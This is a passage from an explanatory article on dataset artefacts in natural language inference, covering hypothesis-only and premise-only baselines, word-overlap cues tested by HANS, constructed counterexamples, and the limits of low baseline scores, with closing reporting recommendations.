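Smaller models have also caught up. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) tested six models on round 3. With the best choice of examples for each model, the three with 4 billion parameters or slightly fewer had macro-F1 scores of 50% to 53%, and the three larger ones had scores of 64% to 67%. A constant answer would score about 17%.

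Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model only on short statements of fact extracted from the sentences and related general knowledge. It scored 48.0% in round 2 of ANLI and 44.9% in round 3, about the same as RoBERTa in 2019. The same model scored 9 to 14 points higher on ANLI when trained on the original text.

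The highest achievable score is probably below 100%, because when Nie and colleagues collected the data, individual verifiers chose the writer's label 84% to 86% of the time, about as often as for SNLI and MultiNLI. Grok's 77.9% is not far below that rate. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026, which may score higher.

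## What a low baseline score does and does not show

A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI and MultiNLI did no better than a constant answer on ANLI, yet a classifier trained on ANLI found cues in it. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey of 69 papers on weaknesses in inference data and models, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) give the general rule that a partial-input score well above chance suggests that the data contain cues. A score near chance, however, does not guarantee that they contain none. The cue may lie in a part of the input that the classifier never received, or the classifier may have failed to learn it. Some experiments also never train a classifier on the hypotheses.

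### Cues that the hypothesis alone cannot reveal

The clearest counterexamples are artificial. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* makes three copies of every SNLI item, one for each label, and replaces each premise with the name of the correct label. "Animals are outdoors" appears once with the premise "Entailment", once with "Neutral" and once with "Contradiction". A hypothesis-only classifier cannot score above one third, but a full-input model can score 100% from the premise alone. A premise-only baseline would also score 100%, which would reveal the artefact.

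A second construction defeats the premise-only baseline too. It adds one of three code words to each premise and one of three others to each hypothesis. The two words together determine the label:

| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
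| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so knowing only the code word in the premise or only the one in the hypothesis leaves all three labels equally likely. Each word alone provides 0 bits of information about the label, while the pair provides all 1.58 bits. In the most extreme version, the dataset consists only of the nine pairs of code words. Both partial-input baselines can then reach an accuracy of only one third, while a lookup table with nine entries scores 100%.

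Nobody would build a real dataset this way, so the paper also searched for such cues in the original SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone, 74.6% with the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise, and 88.3% with the full input. The hypothesis-only version got 29.9% of the items wrong, so the 4.5-point gain from adding the noun equals 15% of these "hard" items.

The 15% is net of any errors the extra noun caused. If the noun caused errors on 2% of all items, the classifier must have solved hard items amounting to 6.5% of all items, or 22% of the hard ones.

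The paper calls the noun an artefact because it seems useless to a human reader. In one example, the premise describes a boy smiling at a camera, and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying." BERT wrongly predicted "entailment" from the hypothesis alone, but predicted "contradiction" when the input also included the word "camera". The training data contain similar items, with a child smiling at a camera in the premise and crying in the hypothesis. In another example, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. A person who knew that the premise mentioned a train would also find this hypothesis more likely, so part of the gain from adding the noun may come from reasonable but incomplete evidence.

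Adding one piece of the premise at a time is a useful check, but it finds only the cues that someone thinks to test. The paper points out that anyone who could list every necessary test would already have a set of rules that solves the task.

A cue can also lie entirely in the premise. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) found a strong one in fact-checking, where the claim corresponds to the hypothesis and the evidence to the premise. They trained models on scientific claims labelled "support", "refute" or "not enough information", and changed only the evidence for the "not enough information" claims between experiments.

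Three pretrained encoders learned to recognise "not enough information" with an F1 of 1.000 when a fixed placeholder text replaced the missing evidence. Their F1 for that label fell to 0.000 on passages that resembled the claim but neither supported nor refuted it. The placeholder was in the evidence, so a claim-only baseline could not have detected it, but a classifier given only the evidence would have.

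### Word overlap and HANS

A cue can be very reliable and still hardly affect a dataset's average score. Word overlap, the best-known cue that depends on both sentences, is an example. According to counts by Gururangan and colleagues, an SNLI hypothesis made up entirely of words from its premise is an entailment about 96% of the time. But only 8.8% of entailed hypotheses are made up this way, so a rule that answers "entailment" for such hypotheses and "neutral" for all others would score only about 36%.

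McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for the same pattern in MultiNLI's training data. Among items whose hypotheses use only words from the premise, they found 2,158 labelled entailment and 261 with other labels. In 133 of the 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these 133 with a separate rule about negation and still treat overlap as a sign of entailment.

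To test for this, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, which has 30,000 items generated from 30 templates. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but only half of the items are entailments. The items fall into three groups. In the first, the hypothesis takes words from the premise in any order. In the second, it takes a run of adjacent words, and in the third, a complete clause.

| Hypothesis taken from the premise | Entailed | Not entailed |
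|---|---|---|
| Words in any order | "The lawyer was advised by the actor." / "The actor advised the lawyer." | "The doctors visited the lawyer." / "The lawyer visited the doctors." |
| Adjacent words | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer." / "Tourists helped the lawyer." | "The senator near the lawyer danced." / "The lawyer danced." |
| Complete clause | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted." / "The judges shouted." | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." / "The actor slept." |

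A model that relies on overlap always predicts "entailment" and scores 50%. The next table gives the accuracy in percent of four models trained on MultiNLI, including SPINN, a network that processes a sentence according to its grammatical structure.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | HANS, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention Model | 72 | 99 | 2 | 50 |
| Enhanced Sequential Inference Model | 77 | 99 | 1 | 50 |
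| SPINN | 67 | 95 | 6 | 51 |
| BERT | 84 | 97 | 12 | 55 |

The scores for each label show that the models got 50% to 55% overall by answering "entailment" almost every time, rather than by guessing.

HANS is also hard for people. Crowd workers averaged 76% and three linguists 97%. But the workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed items (75% and 77%), so difficulty alone does not explain the models' one-sided errors. BERT did not always follow the overlap rule. On non-entailed items, it scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, but 39% when the premise joined two nouns with "and".

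McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new items from the same templates to MultiNLI's training data. BERT's HANS scores rose to 100% in every group, and its MultiNLI accuracy stayed at about 84%. But a model can also learn a new shortcut from added items. When the researchers left out the entailed passives and kept the non-entailed ones, BERT got every entailed passive wrong, although it had labelled them correctly before the extra training. It had probably learned to treat any passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

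The weakness persists in newly trained versions of the same model. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT-base scored 52.4% on HANS after ordinary training, and 9.5% on non-entailed items with words in any order. It also tested a debiasing method in which a second model learns the known cues during training, to discourage the main model from learning them. With cues from single-word PMI, the two scores rose to 60.5% and 40.1%. With a wider set of cues, including some that use both sentences, such as their length ratio, they reached 63.8% and 54.3%. The last figure had a standard deviation of 19 points across training runs, so the advantage over PMI is uncertain.

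The evidence in these studies is less direct for large language models. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models' accuracy tended to be higher when premise and hypothesis had more similar wording. These pairs also tended to have shorter sentences and may simply be easier. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest, but did not test, that overlap in wording may explain why some language models do well on damaged MultiNLI items even when a hypothesis-only classifier gets those items wrong.

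A researcher can test whether word overlap predicts the labels in a dataset by training a classifier only on the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. For checking a model, scoring high-overlap items separately for each label, as in HANS, is more informative.

### Classifiers that fail to learn the cue

Whether a dataset appears to have cues can depend on the choice of learner. On RTE, which has two labels, the word-based hypothesis-only classifier of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis scored 47.7%, below the 52.7% from always giving the most common label. The best partial-input model of Elazar and colleagues reached 63.2% on the same dataset, though it may have received the premise instead of the hypothesis. Its gain over the 52.7% baseline is more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even though it was the best of several models.

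On skewed data, a classifier can learn a weak cue and still not beat the majority-label baseline on accuracy. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's question-only classifier scored 64.5% on recent yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, slightly below the majority-label baseline of 64.9%. But when they tested the same kind of classifier on held-out parts of the training data, its macro-F1 was 0.61. With two labels, a constant answer has a macro-F1 below 0.50 and random guessing does no better than about 0.50, so the wording of the questions probably contains weak cues.

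To help interpret a null result, a researcher can run a positive control by training the same learner on equally many hypotheses from a dataset with known artefacts and seeing whether it finds them. SICK has something close to such a control. The recurrent network of Poliak and colleagues gave every SICK item the majority label after training on 4,500 items. When Kaushik and colleagues trained that network on 8,300 SNLI hypotheses, it scored 60.2%. Since the network can learn SNLI's cues from fewer than twice as many items, SICK probably has no cues that strong, though it could still have weaker ones. A closer control would use 4,500 SNLI hypotheses with SICK's label frequencies.

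Training the classifier on increasing amounts of data also helps. If the score is still rising when all the data is used, a larger dataset would probably reveal more cues. If the classifier gives every item the same label, retraining it on a balanced sample can show whether the skewed labels kept it from learning cues.

A classifier trained on another dataset, as in the first ANLI test, misses cues found only in the dataset being tested. Researchers should therefore train a classifier on one part of that dataset and test it on another. All hypotheses written for one premise should stay in the same part, so that the classifier isn't tested on sentences closely related to those it was trained on.

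### Full-input models without the premise

Some studies remove the premise from the input of a model built for both sentences and call the result a hypothesis-only baseline. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did this with four encoders trained on full RTE items, as one of their corruption tests. Three of them scored between 47.2% and 48.0%. Entailments make up 47.3% of the items, so these three were probably predicting "entailment" almost every time. Their scores show how the encoders behave without a premise, but not what a classifier could learn from the hypotheses.

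The usual way to look for artefacts with a language model is to prompt it without the premise. *SEA-NLI* did this for its 2,160 items about Southeast Asian cultures, most of which GPT-5.2 wrote and people then checked. It concludes that the dataset is robust because the F1 scores were 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% for random guessing. The scores come from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, neither of which had been trained on the dataset's hypotheses.

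The 1,443 items in the dataset's normal set have balanced labels. The paper weights each label's F1 by the label's frequency, which gives the same result as macro-F1 when labels are balanced, so always answering "neutral" would score about 17%. "Neutral" is also a sensible answer when there is no premise, since few sentences are necessarily true or false on their own. The two models scored 21% to 24% on this set, as expected if they mostly answered "neutral".

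The baseline can score low whether the dataset contains strong cues or none. The table compares two invented models on 300 items with balanced labels. Neither model ever answers "entailment".

| | Model with a cue | Model without a cue | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Neutral" answers (correct) | 285 (98) | 240 (80) | 300 (100) |
| "Contradiction" answers (correct) | 15 (12) | 60 (20) | 0 |
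| Accuracy | 36.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Macro-F1 | 23.9% | 24.0% | 16.7% |

The first model is right in 12 of the 15 cases where it predicts "contradiction", so it is using some signal in those hypotheses. The second is right only a third of the time, whichever label it predicts. Their F1 scores are almost identical, and both are well below 33.3%. *SEA-NLI* reports only F1 for this experiment, not answer counts, so its results cannot distinguish the two cases.

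The 33.3% figure is an even poorer reference point for the 717 items in the hard set, where entailments are more common. A classifier that always predicts the same label has a weighted F1 of 2p²/(1 + p), where p is the share of items with that label. It would score 33% if the label made up half of the items, but only 10% if it made up a quarter.

The paper's simple rules provide better evidence, and they show that cues exist. One rule ranks the hypotheses for a premise by length and labels the longest "entailment", the next "contradiction" and the shortest "neutral". It scores 39.0% on the normal set, whereas random ranking would score about 33.3%, with a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. The rule does not use the premise's wording, but it compares several hypotheses, so a classifier that receives one hypothesis at a time would benefit less from length.

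A similar rule based on word overlap scores 54.1% on the normal set, down only slightly from 57.0% before the creators filtered the items to remove shortcuts. The dataset therefore has a considerable overlap cue, which a hypothesis-only test could not have detected.

Prompting a language model can miss many of a dataset's artefacts, even well-documented ones like MultiNLI's. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis prompted six language models without the premises, the models kept only 17% to 39% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI. Qwen3.8-27B kept 27%, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 48%. The researchers' simple word-based classifier, trained on MultiNLI's hypotheses, scored 54.3%, so it made more use of the artefacts than the far more capable Qwen model.

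Training can also give a language model a shortcut it did not use before. When Qiu and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B to judge claims against related but insufficient passages, its average F1 for "not enough information" was 0.79. After they trained it on items with placeholder evidence, that F1 fell to 0.05. A good result from a prompted model therefore does not mean the data are safe to train on.

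### Reading the scores together

The table lists common combinations of accuracy scores, in percent. The first and last rows are invented. The others are rounded results from SNLI, round 3 of ANLI, DPR, ADD-1 and the edited premises of Kaushik and colleagues, in that order.

| Constant answer | Hypothesis only | Full input | What the scores support | What they leave open | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
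| 33 | 34 | 90 | The classifier found no useful cue in the hypotheses | Cues in the premise or the pair, and cues that the classifier missed | Premise-only and overlap baselines, then a stronger hypothesis-only learner |
| 34 | 69 | 89 | The hypotheses predict many labels, and the full-input model probably uses the premise too | How much the full-input model relies on the hypothesis | Premise edits or swaps |
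| 33 | 43 | 44 | The hypotheses contain cues, and this full-input model gains little from the premises | Whether the items were chosen to defeat this kind of model | A different full-input model |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | Neither model learned anything that improves accuracy | Whether the models were too weak, the data too few or the labels unclear | Human agreement and a stronger pretrained model |
| 85 | 85 | 87 | Label frequencies account for most of the accuracy | Cues too weak to change the most likely label | A balanced sample, or usable information in bits |
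| 35 | 15 | 54 | Old hypothesis cues now predict the wrong labels | Whether the edits introduced new cues | A hypothesis-only classifier trained on edited items |
| 33 | 33 (prompted, not trained) | 87 | The model did not use hypothesis cues under this prompt | What a classifier could learn from the hypotheses | Answer counts and a trained hypothesis-only classifier |

Qiu and colleagues recommend recording how each "not enough information" item came about and reporting separate scores for each method of construction. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis recommend adding a hypothesis-only analysis to any study of robustness on NLI data and, where possible, testing on items written after the models' training data. A study that uses a low baseline score as evidence about a dataset should state:

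- the label counts in the training and test data, and the constant answer's score in every metric that the study uses
- the learner, the part of the input it received, and the number and source of its training items
- whether the researchers trained the model on partial inputs or only prompted it, with the exact prompt if they used one
- how often the model gave each answer, and its accuracy for each label
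- a confidence interval for the gain over the constant answer
- the result of the same procedure on a dataset with known artefacts
- the scores of premise-only and overlap baselines
- any filtering or editing of the items, and the models that guided it
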